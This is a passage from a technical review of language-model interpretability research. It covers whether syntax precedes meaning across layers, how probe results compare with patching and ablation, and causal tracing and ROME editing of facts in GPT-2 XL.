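With each sentence represented by the vectors of its last six tokens joined end to end, similarity between syntax twins stayed above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, rose to a high level in the central layers and stayed high until it fell at the last layer. The model therefore continued to represent syntax after it began to represent meaning.

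Both curves are hard to interpret in the early layers. The words in a sentence largely determine its sequence of parts of speech, and in BERT a probe could tag most words correctly from the embeddings alone. High similarity in the first layers may therefore reflect little more than word lookup. The paraphrases start with low similarity partly because Acevedo and colleagues asked for different structures and discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original. The later rise is more informative because shared wording can't explain it.

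### Removing structure, removing meaning

To check what these similarities depend on, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of many sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence. The meanings differ and should roughly cancel out, leaving a vector for the shared structure, which they call a syntactic centroid. For a semantic centroid they averaged a sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They then removed from each sentence vector $X$ the part that points in the direction of its centroid $S$:

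$$X \;\rightarrow\; X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\,S$$

If $X$ were (3, 4) and $S$ were (2, 0), this would leave (0, 4).

Acevedo and colleagues found that removing the syntactic centroid greatly reduced the similarity between twins, and removing the semantic centroid greatly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. As a control, they removed centroids belonging to other sentences, which usually reduced similarity less. The exception was syntax in the middle layers, where removing the wrong centroid also had a strong effect when they joined the token vectors. They have no explanation for this yet, so the evidence that the method isolates syntax is weakest there.

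They also ran two simpler tests. The first used a linear probe to identify a sentence's part-of-speech sequence from 96 possibilities. The second searched for a sentence's paraphrase and counted the result as correct if the paraphrase was among the three closest candidates. The table gives the share of correct answers at each model's best layer.

| Model | Structure: intact | Structure: syntax removed | Structure: meaning removed | Paraphrase: intact | Paraphrase: meaning removed | Paraphrase: syntax removed |
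|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

In all three models, removing meaning did not harm the structure probe's performance at all. It is less clear whether meaning is equally independent of syntax. Removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find but lowered their similarity on the neighbor measure, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax may also remove information that matters to meaning, such as which noun comes before the verb.

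The syntax curves of two smaller models, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, closely resemble DeepSeek-V3's. Paraphrase similarity peaks within the network in all three models, but in Gemma it peaks much earlier than in the others and then falls to its lowest value in the network. Someone who relied on DeepSeek-V3's results to look for meaning in the middle of Gemma could easily choose some of the layers where paraphrase similarity is lowest.

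### Word forms in 25 models

Li and Subramani's selectivity scores show that probes can read inflection, such as tense or number, throughout their 25 models but barely beat the control on a word's base form. They also conclude that word identity fades with depth, which would fit the idea that later layers retain less of a word's surface form. In their results, though, this fading depends heavily on the model. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy, in percent, on English base forms.

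| Model | Input | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 86 | 77 | 67 | 56 | 51 |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | 91 | 81 | 67 | 48 | 31 |
| GPT-2 Small | 84 | 74 | 67 | 62 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 95 | 77 | 81 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 79 | 80 | 82 | 75 |

Accuracy in identifying a word's base form falls steeply through the layers of the two encoders and GPT-2. In Llama 3.1 8B it barely falls, and it rises slightly between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model. The decline also depends on the language. In Turkish, where a word can take many endings, average accuracy across the models tested falls from about 95 to 25 percent.

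In BERT Base, the selectivity of inflection rose throughout the model, from 0.35 at the input to 0.61 at the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose early, from 0.04 at the input to 0.52 a quarter of the way through the layers, and then stayed close to 0.5. Over that first quarter, accuracy on the real labels rose only from 91 to 97 percent, while accuracy on the random labels fell from 87 to about 46 percent. At the input, the probe could apparently do well by recognizing individual words. A few layers later, it had to rely much more on something that past-tense verbs have in common. The early layers do change how the model represents inflection, but nothing in these results suggests that inflection has its own stage that ends when meaning begins.

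Li and Subramani also measured how many independent directions the vectors in each layer vary along. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, one or two directions account for most of the variation, and the number rises again only in the very last layers. Llama, OLMo 2, Gemma and BERT change gradually, without such a drop. The drop coincides with a few very large activation values, around 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in the Llama model. A few such values can dominate the variation without much change in the rest of the vector, and probes could still detect inflection in these layers, so the drop may not reflect a stage of abstraction.

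Li and Subramani's reported experiments don't support the claim in their abstract that strong compression makes steering less effective in the layers where it occurs. When they added vectors to change a word's inflection, the probe's answer changed in 98 to 100 percent of cases throughout the network in most models. The one exception was DeBERTa V3 Large, one of the models that compress gradually, where the effect dropped sharply about three quarters of the way up.

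There is somewhat better evidence that models learn syntax before meaning during training, though this would not mean that they process syntax first each time they read a sentence. In Pythia 6.9B, Acevedo and colleagues found that syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length of sentence vectors very early in training, while the semantic share built up later. Li and Subramani found that inflection could already be decoded well from Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B at the first checkpoints they tested, whereas the representation of word identity kept changing.

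### From single words to analogies

Bogdan compared several levels of meaning. He gave Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, very short texts and trained classifiers on the activations at each layer. For single items, such as "An apple", the classifiers had to predict 20 properties, including whether the object is edible. These properties were easiest to predict from layers 2 to 7.

For relations between two items, one test used people's ratings of how likely an object is to occur in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm. Another asked whether an animal would eat a food. Bogdan trained the classifier for this test on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse, so it could not succeed by remembering particular animals. Relations peaked in layers 8 to 12, and analogies between four items peaked in layers 10 to 15. In the hardest version of the analogy test, the classifier had to distinguish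 "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" from the same text with the last two nouns swapped. Both halves of the swapped text contain related words, so the error shows only when one compares the halves.

This is good evidence of a progression in the small model, although relations and analogies overlap and their peaks differ by only a few layers. However, the progression is between kinds of meaning. Bogdan reports his tests of grammar only in a footnote because he considered them inconclusive. Past, present and future tense were easiest to tell apart in layers 3 to 5, and errors such as "I are" were easiest to detect in layers 3 and 4. Simple and perfect tenses became easier to tell apart up to layer 14 and remained so through the last layer. Some grammar therefore peaks at the same depth as the knowledge that an apple is edible, and some peaks at least as late as most of the analogies,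 neither of which should happen if the model processed syntax in a stage before meaning.

The order also becomes less regular in a larger model. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies each peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33. The peaks were clearest in the attention and MLP outputs added to the residual stream. Bogdan also found two peaks in Qwen2.5 72B but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, so size alone does not explain them.

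A possible clue comes from an experiment in which Bogdan put about 100 words of unrelated filler after the items and read the activations at the last word. Information about the items was still there, but in deeper layers than without the filler. In the 70B model, this information became more readable as the local relations became less readable, and it was strongest at about the depth of the second peak. Bogdan speculates that the model may use the wider context to update its earlier local representations, or that two hierarchies may run in parallel. The experiment does show that the same fact about two words can be most readable at quite different depths, depending on how far back the words are. The best layer for a kind of meaning therefore depends partly on the test text.

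### The case for a pipeline: magnets

The strongest recent defense of the view that models process syntax before meaning is *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026). Penn also co-wrote the 2022 critique of the pipeline in BERT, in which Niu and colleagues doubted that layer depth was a good way to explain the model. Liu and colleagues argue that a measure without a trained probe avoids the objections to the earlier work, and that it shows the pipeline in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 3B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B.

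Their measure relates the direction of vectors to their length. For one token in a text, they compute the cosine similarity between its vector and every token's vector at the same layer. This similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then fit a straight line that predicts each vector's length from its similarity. If the line fits well, the token is a "magnet", and its strength is $R^2$, the share of the variation in length that the line explains. The magnet is attracting if vectors pointing in a similar direction tend to be longer, and repelling if they tend to be shorter, in which case its strength gets a minus sign.

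In a decoder, a token has no access to later tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the model each text twice in a row and analyzed only the second copy, where every token can draw on the complete first copy.

All five models had strong magnets when tested on 100 English paragraphs of about 200 words each. Both attracting and repelling magnets often had strengths of 0.7 to 0.8. In the early layers, the repelling magnets were mostly function words, such as "the" and "was". The correlation between magnet strength and whether a word was a function word or a content word, such as a noun or verb, reached 0.8 and declined with depth. In the middle layers, the balance between repelling and attracting magnets shifted, and in most of the models one kind prevailed by the end. Liu and colleagues interpret this as syntax in the early layers, then a transition, then signs of semantics.

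To test whether magnets affect the model's accuracy, they fine-tuned BERT for two tasks and replaced the vectors of strong magnets with zeros. They removed repelling magnets in layers 1 to 3 and attracting magnets in layers 10 to 12. For comparison, they removed the same number of random tokens. The table gives the accuracy after removal, in percent.

| Layer | Sentiment: random tokens removed | Sentiment: magnets removed | Parts of speech: random tokens removed | Parts of speech: magnets removed |
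|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 83.8 | 80.8 | 78.5 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 81.8 | 85.8 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 91.7 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 76.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 12 | 90.4 | 69.6 | 92.9 | 90.2 |

They also fine-tuned BERT to pick out the part of a paragraph that answers a question. The answer's tokens were more repelling than the others only from layer 9 onward, and in the last layer the separation was almost complete.

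The early ablations are impressive, especially at layer 2, where removing magnets ruined part-of-speech tagging but hurt sentiment classification barely more than removing random tokens did. The contrast at layer 1 is weaker than it looks, because the sentiment score there fell to 61 percent. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50 percent, so the model had lost most of its ability on that task too.

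The late ablations are harder to interpret. In layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy was the same, 94.9 percent, whether Liu and colleagues removed magnets or random tokens. Erasing a word's vector that close to the output should make at least some words harder to tag. Most likely, the BERT fine-tuned for tagging had almost no strong attracting magnets in those layers, so the procedure removed very little. If so, half of the contrast between the two tasks remains untested. (The paper gives the unmodified accuracy as 91.5 percent for tagging and 94.9 for sentiment, but the table suggests they were swapped.) The result on answers is less surprising than it seems, because fine-tuning trains the model to separate the answer from the rest of the text at the last layer.

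For decoders, the only evidence is the magnets. A magnet is defined by a correlation, although its name suggests that it acts on the vectors around it. If function words simply have short vectors that point in similar directions, every one of them will count as a repelling magnet. A word list is also nearly enough to tell function words from content words, and function words are much more frequent, so the pattern might have an explanation that doesn't involve syntax. The later part of the pipeline has no direct support in decoders. In the last layers magnets no longer separate the two kinds of words, the transition looks different in each model (Gemma's balance reverses several times, and Qwen's never settles), and nobody has yet run the ablations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet claim the same causal links for models other than BERT.

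### Why the researchers disagree

The five studies mean different things by both "syntax" and "meaning".

| Work | What stands for syntax | What stands for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | Nothing (the contrast is with repeated words and phrases) | Recurring topics |
| Acevedo and colleagues | The sequence of parts of speech | Paraphrases and translations |
| Li and Subramani | Inflection | Nothing (the contrast is with a word's base form) |
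| Bogdan | Tense and simple errors, in side tests | Properties, relations and analogies |
| Liu and colleagues | Function against content words; part-of-speech tagging in BERT | Sentiment and question answering in BERT |

None of the measures of syntax in decoders requires working out the structure of a sentence. Acevedo and colleagues give the example of "I ate the mango with a spoon", where the last three words modify "ate". Another of their sentences, "I liked the twist in the plot", has the same part-of-speech sequence, but its last three words modify "the twist". The measures omit the tasks closest to what linguists usually mean by syntax, such as identifying the phrases and grammatical links that Tenney and colleagues tested in BERT. An early peak for function words and a flat curve for inflection are therefore compatible, and neither is much evidence of when a decoder parses a sentence.

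Researchers also disagree because some ask where information is present and others ask where it is most prominent. Results from DeepSeek-V3 can support both sides. By the neighbor measure, syntax is present at a fairly steady level throughout the layers. But Acevedo and colleagues also measured how much of a sentence vector's squared length lies along each centroid, and found that the syntactic share was larger in the early layers and the semantic share was larger in the middle ones. The second result, cited alone, could be used to argue for a pipeline. However, the syntactic share can shrink just because a layer adds something else to the vector. In the middle layers, the two centroids together never accounted for more than about 40 percent of the squared length, so most of what the vectors contain there is captured by neither centroid.

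The results also depend on how researchers combine several token vectors into one. When Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors instead of joining them end to end, similarity between syntax twins dropped throughout the network, although it stayed above 0.4, and similarity between paraphrases rose. Averaging discards word order, which is essential to structure and tends to differ between paraphrases. A study that averages token vectors will therefore find less syntax and more meaning at every depth than one that joins them, even in the same model.

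### The version that survives

These results are all compatible with a more modest rule. Information about individual words, including part of speech, inflection and some of their meaning, is readable from the first layers on. Grammatical information mostly remains readable through the last layer. Meaning that depends on combining several words becomes readable later, often around the middle layers, though the depth varies with the model and the length of the text.

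What is readable in decoders' layers supports only a weaker form of "syntax before meaning", in which the order has more to do with how many words a property involves than with whether linguists call it syntax or semantics. The stronger version, in which early layers contain the syntax and later layers replace it with meaning, fails in DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B on the measure of syntax that Acevedo and colleagues used. These studies do not test whether decoders compute syntax first, or depend on it more in their early layers, because the only ablations that compare the two kinds of task are on BERT.

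Even for the weaker rule, the evidence comes from a limited range of models and texts. The newest models in these studies belong to the Gemma 3 family, which Google released in March 2025. The texts were mostly English, and the experiments that separate structure from meaning most carefully used texts of no more than ten words. The rule is a reasonable first guess for models released in 2026, but none of these studies tested it on them.

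## If information can be read from a layer, does the model use it there?

Most of the evidence about syntax and meaning comes from probes, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. To learn how often that happens, researchers have compared probe scores with models' behavior, or changed a layer's activations and measured the effect. Their results show that a probe's success is a poor guide to whether the model uses the information, although some of the best-known findings are weaker than they seem.

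### Probe scores and grammatical behavior

If probes find the syntax that models rely on, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical errors. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoders (including Llama 3.1 8B), seven encoders and four that combine the two designs.

They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover the grammatical links between words. Two kinds predicted how many links separate each pair of words, and the third predicted which word each word depends on. These tasks require the structure of the sentence, unlike identifying part-of-speech sequences or inflection. For most of the models whose layer scores they plotted, the best layer was in the first half of the network.

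The behavioral test was BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability.

Probe scores explained almost none of the differences between models. The adjusted $R^2$ was 0.049, 0.035 and −0.033 for the three probes (it can fall below zero when a predictor is useless). Of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "himself" with their antecedents was significantly related to probe scores, and only for two of the probes. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe that had learned only how similar words are in meaning significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which should be unrelated.

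Agarwal and colleagues also checked four difficult sets sentence by sentence, to see whether the probe found the link that matters, such as the one from subject to verb, in the same sentences where the model made the right choice. In three of the sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60 percent of the time for most models, while two coin tosses would match 50 percent of the time.

This is good evidence against judging a model's grammar by its probe scores. It is weaker evidence about layers, because the comparison used only each model's best layer and nobody intervened on that layer. A model might use the structure that a probe finds and still fail BLiMP for other reasons. The comparison could also have missed a modest relationship, because it covered 32 models with similar overall BLiMP scores.

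### A toy model with a known formula

In ordinary language, nobody knows which intermediate results a model should compute. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, avoided this problem by training small 10-layer decoders on arithmetic. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, the model had to find one digit of $N$ written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

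For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the quotient is about 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and the answer is 15. The formula suggests computing $B^D$, dividing $N$ by it, rounding down and taking the remainder. Three models trained from different random seeds averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on combinations of number and base that they had not seen during training.

Linear probes at the position of the digit $D$ could read the formula's intermediate results, recovering $B^D$ perfectly at layer 0 and the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96 at layer 2. But probes could also read much of this information from the networks before training, so these results alone don't show that the trained model works through the formula.

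Darade and Thorat then patched what the answer positions read from the position of $D$, using runs that differed in only one of the three inputs. If the answer positions were reading the quotient, a change in any input should have affected the answer. Patching from a run with a different $N$ or $B$ never changed the answer. With a different $D$, the model switched to the other run's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The answer positions were therefore getting only $D$ from there, even though the quotient was almost perfectly readable, and the model combined $D$ with $N$ and $B$ later. This is one route in a toy model, but I know of no reason why a larger model couldn't carry unused quantities in the same way.

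### How far apart the two depths can be

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, looked for a gap between what can be read from a language model's layers and what the model uses. They used 48 English, Chinese and German sentences like "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is the one who would leave, and "John promised Mary to leave", where it is John. Picking the name nearest to "to leave" therefore gives the wrong answer when the verb is "promised", though it works for "told".

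For each sentence, they tested whether a linear probe could recover the right person, whether the logit lens favored that person at a middle layer, and whether the model answered correctly when asked. In all seven models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 families, the probe did at least as well as the lens, and the lens did at least as well as the model's answers. In Qwen3 0.6B Instruct, the probe scored 83 percent, the lens 67 percent and the model's answers 51 percent.

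The procedure favors this order. The probe's score is the highest over all layers and several combinations of tokens, and the lens's score is the highest over all layers, but the score for answers is averaged over two question formats. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

Lu and colleagues also report that the gap persists in Qwen3 14B Instruct. On "promised" sentences, the model scored 58 percent in one format and the probe scored 100 percent. But the model scored 94 and 96 percent in two other versions, which averaged over both orders of the answer options. So much of the model's apparent failure to use the information may come from how the question was asked. In the six smaller models, the probe's accuracy on such sentences fell by at least 30 points when its training data left out the verb being tested, so the probe had probably learned which verbs go with which answer.

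To find where the information affects the answer, they copied the vectors of both names and the final verb from one sentence into another, one layer at a time. The gain is how much more often this corrected a wrong answer when the model had answered the source sentence correctly than when it had not. These are the results for "promised" sentences:

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for patching | Gain at that layer |
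|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, base | 18 | 18 to 20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 0.6B Instruct | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 14B Instruct | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

The two depths nearly coincide in the base models but are ten layers apart in the models further trained to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues conclude that this training moves the usable form of the information to later layers. That would matter a great deal to anyone who uses a probe to choose layers, but the evidence is thin. They began patching at the probe's best layer, so they could not have found an earlier peak. In the 14B model, the gain was already between 0.14 and 0.19 from layer 22 onward, so "five to ten layers later" is a safer description. Ten layers is a quarter of that model's depth but more than a third of the 0.6B model's.

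*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a wider gap for a conversation partner's expertise, which a model must infer during the conversation. The study used synthetic dialogues about planning research, in which models played people at four levels of expertise. In the one model studied, expertise was most readable in the early layers, and probe accuracy fell to near chance before the midpoint. Patching in a difference in expertise at the most readable layer had barely any effect. Patching in the same difference past the midpoint transferred it almost completely, an effect more than ten times as large.

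The measured effect was on a fixed readout at a late layer, not on what the model writes. A change made close to the readout also passes through fewer layers that could alter it. A random control and a diagnostic without a probe place the transition at the same layer, but neither shows that the model would have replied differently. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) found that patching changed a probe's output but not the behavior of the two models tested, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The change in the probe's output was almost guaranteed, because patching changed the probe's input.

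The expertise result also shows that a patch can work where a probe finds almost nothing, as happened past the midpoint. The model may have moved the information to a form or a token that the probe missed, or the later layers may respond to a signal they don't normally receive.

Whether patches work in earlier or later layers depends on the experiment. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, patches to Llama models changed the answers to simple tasks up to a certain depth and mostly stopped working in later layers. One likely reason is that the model had already copied the information to unpatched tokens.

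### Removing what the probe found

Amnesic probing tests more directly whether a model uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a property and removed from every vector the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none could do better than always guessing the most common label. If BERT uses the property, removing it should make BERT worse at predicting words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

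The table shows what happened at the last layer of BERT-base, which predicted about 94 percent of words correctly before any removal. (The words were visible in the input, so the task was easy.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
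| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probes were quite good at detecting where phrases start, but removing this information did not harm the model. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical links is nearly uninformative, because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

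Elazar and colleagues also removed part of speech from one layer at a time. Probes could read it with over 80 percent accuracy at every layer, but removing it hurt most at layer 11, where it lowered BERT's accuracy by 41 percentage points. When BERT had to fill in hidden words instead, removal hurt most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read part of speech accurately only toward the last layers. The layers where BERT uses part of speech therefore depend on the task, and probe accuracy did not identify them in either case.

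Amnesic probing can overstate how much a model uses a property, because the directions it removes may also contain other information correlated with that property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that two newer removal methods, unlike the original, passed control tests for this problem.

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for side effects of ablation in newer decoders. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's vector as a sum of learned features, few of which are active at once. At four depths in GPT-2 small, three Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models, they picked features that were more active on BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences than on its grammatical ones. If these features detect errors, ablating them should make ungrammatical sentences more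 probable, leave grammatical sentences alone, and affect the ungrammatical ones more.

The first condition often held, for instance on all 13 phenomena in the two smallest Gemma models. By Hardy and Padó's count, all three held for just one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2. For subject-verb agreement, for example, ablating GPT-2's candidate features at layer 10 raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 on average, but it also raised that of grammatical sentences by 0.23. Someone who tested only the ungrammatical sentences might have concluded that layer 10 contained an error detector. The result doesn't rule out such detectors, because the autoencoders may have failed to isolate the right features. The paper also places the best layers in GPT-2 in the middle of the network, as earlier work would suggest, but for eight of the 13 phenomena the best layer was layer 10 of 12.

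### When later layers compensate

An intervention can also make a component look less important than it is. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could recover most of it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that after they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another compensated, which researchers call self-repair.

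Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads in several model families. A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If no other component reacted, ablating the head would lower the logit by that amount. Self-repair is the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

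Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the drop in the logit understates the head's direct effect by more than half.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Self-repair happens partly because ablating a head tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so the final normalization step scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling alone makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect in many layers. Some later neurons also normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes the subtraction too, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

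Self-repair and amnesic probing therefore tend to mislead in opposite directions. Rushing and Nanda think ablations can still identify the main parts of a circuit, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. Ablations are most likely to misclassify components of borderline importance.

### What probes can establish

A model doesn't necessarily use information at a layer just because a probe can read it there. Barez and colleagues go further, saying that probing alone generally gives no actionable understanding of a model's mechanisms. That is fair for claims about computation, but some uses of probes don't need such claims. For example, a probe that monitors a model for signs of deception only has to recognize deception reliably, whether or not the model uses the directions the probe reads.

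Probes also take little enough compute to run on every layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the common practice of using them to shortlist layers for later interventions. This is sensible if the shortlist is long enough, but in the experiment on partners' expertise, a shortlist based on probe accuracy would have left out the layers where patching had an effect.

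Probes and interventions agree more often when they test the same thing. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probe results for Chameleon 7B, a model that handles both images and text. A probe with access to the whole vector did equally well at every layer, so its results didn't single out any layer. A second probe used only the direction along which the researchers intervened. It was informative from layer 0 to layer 15 and perfect at layer 5, where the intervention also had its largest effect. But in BAGEL, another such model, probes succeeded only in certain layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect.

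Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied the same question inside a single layer. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they split a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 200 features most aligned with the probe, only 22 were also among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating 16 of these shared features flipped 13 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for random ones. Some of that difference comes from the selection itself, since the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller on statements not used to choose the features, at 12.2 against 8.5 percent.

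The probe still helped Tiwari and colleagues find features that affected the model's answers. Ablating 16 features chosen by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, which accounts for how active they were, flipped 17.6 percent of answers. Ablating the 16 features that aligned best with the probe's weights flipped 6.1 percent.

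## Are facts stored in the middle layers?

The claim that models store facts in their middle layers rests on interventions, so it has stronger evidence than claims that rest on probes alone. Researchers found that the MLPs about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL matter most when it recalls a fact, and that editing one of these MLPs could change the fact it recalls. Later studies found a similar site in newer models but also showed that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

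*BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021) gave an earlier hint that middle layers contain facts. The study gave BERT-base sentences with a missing word, such as the name of Alabama's capital, and trained a separate decoder for each of the 12 layers to fill the gap. Intermediate layers contributed 17 to 60 percent of the knowledge found, so testing only the last layer underestimates how many facts BERT has learned. However, most types of relation were still easiest to recover from the last layer. Only 7 percent were easiest to recover from an intermediate layer, and for 15 percent the score roughly doubled in the last layer. The results show that some facts can be read from earlier layers but not from the last, which doesn't establish where those facts are stored.

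### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the activations that matter when a decoder recalls a fact. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The Space Needle is the subject of the fact. Tracing takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation.
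2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but overwrite one activation, such as the vector of the subject's last token at layer 15, with its value from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

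The effect of the restored activation is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the probabilities for a similar prompt in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one vector raised the corrupted-run probability to 0.401, that vector's effect would be 0.4. Repeating the restoration run for every token and layer maps where restoration helps.

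Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, so a large effect does not show that the restored layer produced the information. Restoring the vector at the end of "Space Needle" in an early layer may do little more than restore the name, and later layers still have to produce the city.

### The site in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicts correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring a vector helped most in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject, where restoring the vector at layer 15 of 48 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

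At that token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. But restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. The reported peak at layer 17 therefore covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the subject's vector while holding the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention in its corrupted state made no such difference. This is good evidence that the MLPs in between are needed to turn a representation of the name into information about the thing named. Meng and colleagues proposed that each of these MLPs adds some of what the model knows about the subject, and that attention in higher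 layers copies the total to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

Some results differ from the averages. For a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the product's name. In GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2 XL, but the MLPs still played a large role.

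### Editing a fact with ROME

If a middle MLP stores a fact, changing its weights should change the fact the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats an MLP's second weight matrix, $W$, as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. Geva and colleagues give a similar account, but they place the memory in individual units rather than in the whole matrix.

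To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key $k_*$, the average activation inside the MLP at the subject's last token over about 50 texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it there. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

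Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and the edit uses it to limit changes to their values. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, $k_*$ is (1, 0) and its value has to change by (3, 0). The key (0, 1) then keeps its old value, but the value of the key (0.5, 0.5) shifts by (1.5, 0). The edit can therefore also change the values for subjects with similar keys.

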